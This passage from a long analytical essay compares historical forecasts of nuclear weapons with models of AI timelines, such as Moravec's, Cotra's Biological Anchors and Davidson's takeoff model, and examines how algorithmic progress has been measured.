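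The French laboratory would not join, and its refusal alone was enough to defeat the plan. The French had already published that fission releases neutrons, and they doubted that every other laboratory would keep to a pact proposed by a few refugees. An American news release had also led them to believe, wrongly, that a group in Washington had published the same discovery before them. In April they reported between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

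A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down without losing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but the head of the Columbia effort persuaded him to withhold it. Later that year German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption inaccurately, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Turner also withheld his plutonium paper. By the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded the journals to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them.

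Some of the leaks in this system came from people who didn't realize why their results mattered. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted, because they hadn't connected their work with fission. An outsider with the right question in mind could have learned a great deal from that paper, but other readers would have seen only a report on an obscure new element.

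### What Flyorov inferred from the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, searched Western journals in 1942 and found that papers on fission had stopped about two years earlier. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) describes how he concluded that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. That timing fits well with the work of Breit's committee, which began in the summer of 1940.

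Flyorov could learn something from the silence because many papers on fission had appeared before it. But the same silence could come from a programme close to success or from one that had barely started. European scientists had stopped publishing on anything of military interest when the war began, and Breit had imposed his censorship long before the United States had a bomb project of any size. Flyorov could infer that somebody took the bomb seriously, but not when it would be ready. He was also too worried about Germany. According to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, investigators found in 1944 that the German programme was far behind.

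Stalin started a bomb programme in late 1942 or early 1943, but the Wilson Center describes it as small, and the programme's director was still pleading for more support in September 1944. The Center credits intelligence reports as well as Stalin's scientists for the decision to start it. Spies had better information than Flyorov, though his deduction was clever.

### How US intelligence dated the Soviet bomb

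After 1945 American analysts had an advantage that nobody forecasting a first invention has, because their own country had already built the thing. They still got the date wrong. The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the estimates from the first to the last:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
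| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these. That was about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one. According to *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009), CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date three weeks after the test, although an Air Force weather plane had by then collected radioactive debris from it. The CIA's director later claimed that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly true counting from the earliest date.

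The analysts estimated the date of the first Soviet bomb mainly from the Allies' own experience. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit.

This worst case was wrong by only about four months. Most of the error in the 1953 date came from the further assumption that the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans had been. Steury thinks the analysts probably assumed this because they expected Western export controls and the Soviet shortage of rich uranium ore to hold the programme back. The estimates included plenty of warnings, and the analysts called the first one educated guesswork, but they later became more confident even as their dates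 became less accurate.

The clearest evidence that uranium reserves set the number of bombs is the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a one-page memorandum to the president. Geologists and field reports had convinced the agency that the Soviets had more uranium than it had thought, so it raised its estimate of how many bombs they could produce. It found no reason to change the argument of its previous report. It now expected at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950, or about ten a year in either case. It based the timing on American, British and Canadian experience.

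A State Department note explains how analysts reached the stockpile figure in the July 1949 estimate. They took the 2,500 tons of uranium metal they expected the Soviets to have by 1957 and assumed that Soviet reactors would extract plutonium at twice the rate American reactors had achieved so far. Without that assumption, the maximum stockpile could fall by as much as half. The earliest date for a Soviet bomb, mid-1950, rested partly on a newly completed chemical plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium. According to the note, though, the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

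The uranium figures did affect the date indirectly, because analysts used them to dismiss better evidence. From late 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was making 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Only nuclear work required calcium this pure in such quantities. It was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and analysts recognised that this implied two plutonium reactors. But they thought the Soviets had only about 2,700 tons of uranium oxide, including ore still in the ground. A programme that needed so much calcium would have used all the oxide in less than four years, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly.

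The reserve figures came from pre-war geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the West had no direct evidence of. Steury suggests that the analysts, many of whom were physicists and engineers, trusted a number that looked like hard data over an informant's report. A forecaster who favors quantifiable evidence can make the same mistake.

### Espionage and the knowledge term

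Soviet bomb scientists also learned from spies. A review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* says the 1949 device followed Klaus Fuchs's recipe for setting off plutonium. Fuchs was a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The Soviets also had the official American account of the project, published in 1945, and knew that a bomb could work. American analysts believed until at least July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from espionage.

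In Yudkowsky's terms, espionage moved K(t) in Moscow closer to K(t) in Los Alamos. This change was not visible in uranium production or scientific journals. Historians can't say exactly how much time espionage saved, but an estimate that ignored it was bound to predict the Soviet bomb too late. German scientists working in the Soviet Union also helped. American intelligence knew about many of them, but its analysts thought the shortage of rich ore cancelled out that advantage too.

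General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) shows that Groves had consulted the industrialists who built his plants. In June 1945 the president of DuPont thought a plutonium works would take the Soviets at least four or five years, assuming they already had the basic plans. The head of Westinghouse said a different type of plant would take them at least three years with German help. An executive at Union Carbide estimated ten years for the type of plant his company ran. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets would need at least a decade even with complete American blueprints.

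The Soviets needed four years. The DuPont estimate was about right, and its condition about plans was nearly met. Groves probably knew more than anyone about how hard it was to build a bomb, yet his forecast was twice as long as the longest of the others. Knowing one's own project well is a poor guide to how long a rival will take, especially if one assumes, as Houghton says Groves did, that the rival will have to do everything the same way.

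### The cases nobody retells

These stories can't show how often forecasters predict breakthroughs too late, because people remember them for forecasts that were badly wrong in that way. If Wilbur Wright had been one of the many experimenters who never flew, nobody would have recorded his prediction that flight was fifty years away.

Technologies that people expected too early are just as easy to find. During the war, American scientists feared that Germany was well ahead of them in building an atomic bomb, but Germany never built one. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These cases alone would suggest that experts always expect technologies too early. Together the two lists support a wide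 forecast but don't show whether its median should be earlier or later.

A broader sample should help, and the best-known attempt to collect one is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the old rate it put the trend. For example, a trend that stands at 600 units and rises by two units a year would take 100 years to reach 800. If it reaches 800 in five years, the jump is worth 95 years.

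Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had one of a hundred years or more. There were 88 jumps in all, including 39 of at least a century. Many came from sparse or irregular data, where a surprising point could mean that the analyst had fitted the wrong trend line. Only 14 jumps were both at least a century in size and clear departures from the earlier trend. Ten events caused them, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

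Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts warns that this is an upper bound, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, classifies 12 of 50 technologies in a separate sample as having had a big discontinuity. If a stricter check confirmed a third of those, as the post assumes for the comparison, the share would be 8%. AI Impacts also calculates an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. That average depends heavily on long stretches of ancient and medieval history in which little happened, so applying it directly to a modern industry would be a mistake.

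The study also measures jumps in performance, which is slightly different from measuring surprise. The Soviet bomb astonished Washington, but it was no jump in the power of explosives, because the Americans already had the bomb. The Wrights' flight of 1903 doesn't count as a jump in airspeed either, since the record of airspeeds begins with it. The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped in 1919, when aircraft first had the range to cross without stopping and beat ships by a wide margin. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years by then, so someone could have predicted this jump by following aircraft, though not from the Atlantic record alone. The first atomic bombs were equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but showed no clear progress in energy per dollar.

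Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. One was the playing strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition accuracy, which improved sharply in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the deep learning boom. The image recognition result is weak because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare AlexNet with. A ten-year threshold is also too coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, an insight that increased it 250,000-fold would put developers only five years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as a discontinuity in the study.

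## Models that estimate how much compute AGI needs

Nobody has built an AGI, so forecasters have mostly based their estimates of R(K), the compute needed to build one, on the human brain. They then estimate when developers will be able to afford that much compute. Hans Moravec was doing this in the 1970s, and Ajeya Cotra did it far more thoroughly in 2020. Many people already think her median date is about twenty years too late, but they disagree about why.

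### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In the early 1970s Moravec was working on robot vision with a mainframe much too slow to interpret stereo images in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that most AI researchers then thought computers were already fast enough. His adviser, John McCarthy, wrote that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. In Yudkowsky's terms, McCarthy thought C(t) was high enough and K(t) too low, while Moravec thought C(t) was far too low as well.

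By the mid-1980s, Hans Moravec had a way to estimate the brain's computing power. The retina detects edges and motion, and computer vision programs did roughly the same job, so he counted the operations a program would need to match it, which came to about a billion per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain, which his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* equates to ten thousand Cray supercomputers. He then extended the historical fall in the cost of computing. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030.

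Yudkowsky attributes a date of 2010 to Moravec, but that is Moravec's date for the supercomputer. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that Moravec expected human-level machines sometime between 2010 and 2030, which is a fairer reading of the book.

The hardware arrived early, with several supercomputers passing 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Moravec points out that roboticists had no access to these machines, and that the self-navigating vehicles of the time ran on about a billion operations a second, which he compares to the brainpower of a guppy. Access would not have been enough, though, because nobody had a program that could produce human-level AI with 10¹³ operations a second.

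His figure also covers only running a mind, not training one. A brain that performs 10¹³ operations a second performs about 10²² in thirty years. OpenAI used about 10²³ operations, ten times as many, to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was not an AGI. The methods of 2020 therefore could not do what a brain does with 10²² operations.

### How Biological Anchors works

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate R₀, the fixed target in the effective-compute condition. R₀ is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk.

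The main version of the estimate begins with how much computation the finished model would use while running. Cotra's central figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, meaning the work that corresponds to one second of human thought. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, an allowance for how sophisticated the designs of 2020 seemed to be. From typical ratios in existing neural networks she inferred that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training requirement is then

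training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of such horizons in the training data, which grows with the number of parameters. The horizon length is roughly how much experience the model has to go through before training can tell whether it did well.

Cotra called the horizon length H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible. She gives the example of a model that answers customer service calls. A call may last several minutes, but most of the training would go into producing sensible English, where the horizon is closer to a single word. Other abilities might need a horizon of years, because natural selection shaped them over whole generations. The median requirement ranges from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on H. At 10¹⁶ FLOP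 per subjective second, even the low end amounts to more than 30 million years of experience.

She split this estimate into short, medium and long horizons and added three anchors of other kinds:

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest total reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: the computation a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
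| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome: a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution: the computation in all animal brains in our ancestry | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

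Cotra turned each anchor into a probability distribution and combined them, giving the neural network versions the most weight. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, describes the combined distribution as spreading real probability from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

The model also estimates how much compute developers can afford. In her best guess, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and its cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest economy, which grows 3% a year. These assumptions give the largest training run anyone would pay for in any year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the probability that training it would take no more compute than that run, after accounting for efficiency gains up to then.

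In this model, effective compute grows about 2.4x to 2.6x a year from 2025 until spending nears its limit. That rate is the product of three annual factors. Cheaper compute contributes 1.32, higher spending contributes 1.41, and better methods contribute 1.26 if the compute requirement halves every three years or 1.41 if it halves every two.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gives the result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She says this was close to her overall view at the time.

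### Steady progress and breakthroughs

Cotra's model allows for missing insights. She distinguished steady progress, which lowers the compute requirement a little each year, from a breakthrough that brings it down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to something feasible. Her spreadsheet has an entry for the probability that training would take more compute than any of the anchors allow, and a forecaster who expects breakthroughs can lower that probability for later years. This is a sensible way to represent an undiscovered insight, though the probability itself is a guess.

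Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into trends in algorithmic progress, and that she had thought about it less than the other three main parts of her model. Alexander (2026) quotes the passage at length in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Her main source on steady progress was an experiment with image recognition networks, in which the compute needed to match an old result halved about every 16 months. The same paper reported halving every 13 months for a kind of optimisation software. A colleague's reading of an older study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

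She then chose slower rates than most of these, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on those narrow tests, whereas nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to prefer a different adjustment, some of them in the opposite direction.

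The limits in the last column of the table matter as much as the rates, though Alexander doesn't discuss them in his review. Cotra assumed that better methods could cut the short-horizon compute requirement by at most a factor of 100 by the end of the century. At the 3x a year that later studies report, developers would reach that limit in a little over four years.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in 2023. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that he took the compute requirement from Biological Anchors and added AI's effect on its own development. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

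In Davidson's model, the growth of each input depends on how much labour, money and compute goes into research on chips and software, whereas Cotra set it in advance. AI systems with more effective compute can do a larger share of that research, so efficiency improves faster, which adds more effective compute. Davidson's central estimate is that going from AI that could do 1% of tasks to AI that could do 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes another four.

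At a steady 2.5x a year, those last four orders of magnitude would take ten years. Davidson expected them to take about three, given the feedback and much heavier investment once investors see what AI can do, according to Alexander's earlier essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander reports that this change moved the median forecast for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's model leaves less room for a missing idea than Cotra's. According to Open Philanthropy's page for the full report, the model counts all algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute per unit of physical compute, and AGI comes from improving and scaling current approaches rather than from discovering a new paradigm. In the model, doubling software research effort yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Research spending therefore produces insights at a known rate, and progress never stops because one is missing.

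### What the report card found

*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) compared Davidson's settings with data that Epoch AI had since collected. Physical compute for training had been growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms had been getting about 3x more efficient each year, for a combined growth rate of roughly 12x a year. Davidson had assumed about 2.5x.

Alexander's review, which made these findings widely known, gives different totals. It puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7x a year (3.6x from more physical compute and 3.0x from better algorithms) and the growth Cotra and Davidson had expected at 3.6x. The difference between 10.7x and 12x is unimportant, but the expected 3.6x is doubtful. It may be a slip, because the review gives the same number for the actual growth of physical compute alone.

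A simple calculation helps to choose between the figures. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and Alexander describes the distance to AGI in these models as twelve orders of magnitude, which would put AGI near 10³⁵. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, crossing that distance takes 12/log₁₀ g years:

| Annual growth of effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders | Date, starting from 2020 |
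|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12x | 11.1 | 2031 |

Crox's rate of 2.5x reproduces Cotra's median and matches the rates in her spreadsheet, while the 3.6x rate gives a median eight years earlier than hers. This check is rough because a constant rate ignores her model's limits on spending and efficiency, but it favours Crox's number.

Alexander thinks both authors did well on spending and the price of compute but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected 30% a year, and he puts it at 200%. But Davidson's settings also underestimated the growth of physical compute. He had the share of world output spent on chips growing 19% a year, the share of chips used for training growing about 55%, and world output growing 3%. Together these make physical compute grow 1.9x a year, and the actual rate was more than twice that. His rate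 for algorithms was too low by a factor of 2.3 (1.3x a year instead of 3x). So nearly half the error in growth came from compute, which forecasters can measure.

Nor did the new growth rates produce the date of 2030 by themselves, as a reader of Alexander's review might suppose. Crox made two changes and reported the effect of each on the date when AI could automate the whole economy:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
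|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

He also worked out scenarios in which growth slows by different amounts. Their dates range from 2026 to 2035, and his overall estimate is about 2030.

The second change is much more debatable, as Crox admits. He estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and used Davidson's figures for how much more compute it would take to automate all of the tasks. This lowered the requirement 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He had some evidence for the 2.5%, including a test in which the best models matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours. But he says the figure is hard to base on data, and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change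 the result substantially.

This change bases the compute requirement on what current models can do and a guess about how much they still need to improve, instead of on the brain. The fact that the 2030 date matches present opinion is therefore weak evidence that Biological Anchors was right apart from its growth rates.

### One wrong parameter or several

Alexander concludes that Cotra got almost everything right, but that one bad estimate, of algorithmic progress, was enough to make the forecast wrong. He writes that correcting that estimate alone would have brought the forecast very close to right.

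If the distance is again twelve orders of magnitude and Cotra's post-2025 growth in spending and price applies throughout, raising algorithmic progress to 3x a year moves the date from about 2050 to 2036. Raising physical compute growth to 3.6x a year instead moves it to 2037 or 2038, and raising both moves it to 2032. Algorithmic progress was therefore the largest single error, as Alexander says, but only slightly larger than the error in physical compute.

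The limits on efficiency gains would also have made the forecast date later. If better methods can contribute only a factor of 1,000, as in the medium-horizon anchor, physical compute has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude. At 3.6x a year that takes 16 years, so a forecaster who corrected the rate but not the limits would still have predicted 2036, four or five years too late.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had made a different criticism, which Alexander endorses. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than distributions, for efficiency growth and the price of compute. Cotra had carefully expressed her uncertainty about the compute requirement, but the growth rate determines how many years each order of magnitude takes. One order takes two and a half years at 2.5x annual growth and eleven months at 12x.

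Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had thought growth rates of 2.5x, 5x and 12x a year equally likely. Growth over the same twelve orders of magnitude would then finish in 2050, 2037 or 2031, so the median date is 2037 and there is a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives around 2031. Cotra's spreadsheet gave about 8% by 2030. Hobbhahn's remedy would have helped even a forecaster with no better information about algorithms, so it is more useful than advice to pick the right number, but the forecaster does have to consider 12x possible. Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data.

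The blogger nostalgebraist also noticed the weak point. His main complaint was that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, and that hasn't mattered much so far. But he added that Cotra had focused on the wrong things, since so much depended on an input she had hardly studied.

### Whether the method was sound

Yudkowsky's objection depends less on which parameter was wrong. He argues that if nobody knows how an AGI would work, an estimate of the compute it needs has no connection to the real number, and a good result would be luck. Alexander concedes that it is still hard to tell whether the anchors were well chosen or lucky. He defends them partly by noting that the highest and lowest cancel out, so a forecast based only on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is almost the same.

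One person who replied to his review saw this as a reason for more suspicion. Almost all the computation in the evolution anchor happens in the nervous systems of nematode worms, which have little to do with how humans became intelligent. If a method produces absurd estimates at the top and bottom, the fact that they cancel out doesn't support the middle estimate, which came from the same method. This is a fair point about averaging, but the three kinds of neural network estimate weaken it because they have their own rationale, based on how training data has grown with the size of real models.

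Alexander's argument for the middle anchor depends on treating task length as Cotra's horizon, which is actually the wait for feedback during training. He says that AI models already do tasks that take people an hour or more, and that this rules out the short-horizon anchor because AGI has not arrived. But a task can be much longer than its horizon, as in Cotra's example of a customer service call. Success at hour-long tasks also doesn't show what would happen at her short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP, about 100 million times what GPT-3 took.

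Soon after the 2021 dialogue, Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how people will develop transformative AI. Those who used her model only as a soft upper bound can say that it has held up, because opinion has moved to earlier dates. But a bound that is twenty years too late is not much help in planning for the next five years.

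Yudkowsky had expected AGI before the 2050s because he thought either deep learning would pay off sooner than Cotra estimated or researchers would find something better. Alexander credits him for this and thinks deep learning did pay off sooner. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but he gave no date of his own to check.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws instead of biological comparisons to put a bound on how much compute AGI needs. But it still needs a figure for algorithmic progress, along with investment and hardware prices, so it can go wrong in the same way as the biology-based models.

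### Whether the date came first

Another commenter on Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. The commenter suggested that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Such an adjustment needn't be dishonest or even conscious. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040. Opinion around her was moving in the same direction, and she attributed the changes largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

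Alexander replied that he had come to believe this less after considering it. He argued that Cotra had almost no other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from, and that her forecast would have been far too late even without her downward adjustment. If the compute requirement halves every 16 months, or falls by a factor of 1.68 a year, her other rates give a forecast of about 2044, six years earlier than her median but still well after 2030. The commenter answered that the 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have adjusted other parts of the model if she had wanted an earlier date.

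Daniel Kokotajlo's experience with Cotra's spreadsheet showed how much freedom users had in choosing its inputs. He recalls replacing each value at the time with the one he found most plausible and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe.

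None of this proves that social pressure produced Cotra's date, and the theory is hard to test because almost any inputs would fit it. It applies equally to the corrected version. In 2025, when many people in the field expected AGI within a few years, Crox chose 2.5% for current automation, and Alexander remarks that the resulting date of 2030 matches current opinion. AGI has not arrived, so these reviews compare an old forecast with newer ones, and Cotra's median will have been closer than Crox's if AGI comes in 2045.

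The question matters in practice because institutions act on such dates. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky alleges that Open Philanthropy reached its timelines by invalid reasoning and that those beliefs controlled funding. He invites others to dispute this.

### Hidden insights or badly measured public ones

The error in physical compute arose because companies spent more on training than Davidson's settings allowed, not because of secret ideas. It is harder to determine why algorithmic progress was 3x a year and not 1.3x, and whether the difference came from laboratories' unpublished work.

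Most of the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress probably didn't come from unpublished insights. Alexander attributes it to the choice of test. Cotra took a measurement of how public methods had improved at matching a 2012 image recognition result, which was an easy task by 2019, and applied it to a different problem. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

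*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) brings together three later estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8x improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can download, and got about 3x. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025. If open models improved 3x a year, then 1.3x was too low even without counting methods used only inside the most secretive companies.

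Amodei's higher number could include gains that Anthropic had not published. If it does, and the leading laboratories improved 4x a year for five years while everyone else managed 3x, the leaders would end up 4.2 times more efficient, equivalent to about seven months of progress at 12x annual growth. The gap between 3x and Davidson's 1.3x over the same five years is a factor of 65, or about 20 months. On these figures, mismeasuring public progress distorted the forecast far more than missing unpublished progress did.

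This conclusion is tentative because Amodei was guessing, and the difference between 3x and 4x is within the uncertainty of such estimates. Developers of open models may also have learned from the secretive companies, in which case some of the 3x came from insights that were originally withheld. Amodei was one of two technical advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to her report, though she warns that the conclusions are hers alone. Talking with a leading researcher was evidently not enough to correct the rate.

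The clearest case of a withheld insight in these years is the training on chains of reasoning behind o1, and the discovery that models do better when they spend more compute on an answer. Alexander counts it as one of only two changes in the long-run trends, and thinks it is too small to explain an error measured in orders of magnitude. A critic of his defence of averaging replied that it is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it let models improve quickly while training compute grew less than before. Another reader answered that the gain was worth perhaps two years of progress and can't be repeated indefinitely, since at some point computing a long answer costs more than hiring a person. If two years is about right, the insight mattered a good deal to anyone forecasting 2030, but it explains only a small part of a twenty-year error.

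Crox's lower requirement is harder to attribute to a single cause. He reduced it because 2024 models could do more research work than Davidson's curve implied at their level of compute. Perhaps their developers had found better methods than the 3x rate accounts for, or perhaps the brain was a poor guide from the start. Either would explain what he observed, so his data can't distinguish a change in K(t) from a mistake about R(K).

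## Measurements of algorithmic progress, public and proprietary

Researchers have tried two ways to measure algorithmic progress directly. In an experiment, they train old and new methods on the same task and compare how much compute each one needs. In a regression, they fit a statistical relationship to the scores, dates and training compute of models that companies have already released, and infer how much less compute a given score takes each year. Experimenters can test only methods whose details they know. A regression can include a model built with secret methods, but the analyst needs a reliable figure for its training compute and may never learn why the model did well.

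### Retraining old methods

Cotra's main source was an experiment on image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had taken in 2012. Part of the saving reflects how long AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, the saving would have been 30 times.

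The share of progress credited to better methods also depends on the choice of performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. Early designs may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case almost all the credit goes to better methods.

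In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a regression to estimate that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used ablation experiments to try to find out which ideas produced this gain. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same result. Most changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All the improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so some of the ideas evidently overlap.

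They then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better training data, and 1.6x for better tokenization. Combined with the gains they had measured, these came to 76x, about 1/290 of the 22,000x they were trying to explain.

Training data was the largest of the three, and Patel and Han (2026) later tested its effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data saved 12x in compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one saved 3.7x. Making both changes saved 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well short of the 44x expected from multiplying the separate savings.

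Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of that work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which lets developers use more compute but doesn't reduce the compute a small experiment needs. They also suspect that selecting data carefully helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

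### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the missing efficiency to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with compute. If it keeps growing at the rate they measured in small models, even an early Transformer has a 352x advantage at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for 2023.

A second improvement also grew with scale. Developers had been following a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and in 2022 researchers showed that the rule gave too little to data. Correcting it was worth about 3.7x at the same budget. The remaining improvements contributed 2.6x, so the total is

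352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. This is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the gap is far narrower than 290. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two ideas whose value grows with scale account for 88% of the total.

This makes it difficult to give a single yearly rate of progress. Suppose that the advantage of a new method over an old one grows as a power of compute:

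f(C) = (C/C₀)^a

If an algorithm's advantage over a baseline scales as compute to the power a, multiplying compute by g each year multiplies the measured advantage by g^a, even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues use g = 4.1 and calculate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, so a is about 0.35. The same models have a constant 2x advantage over an ordinary Transformer, so the yearly growth against that baseline is zero, and both growth rates are correct.

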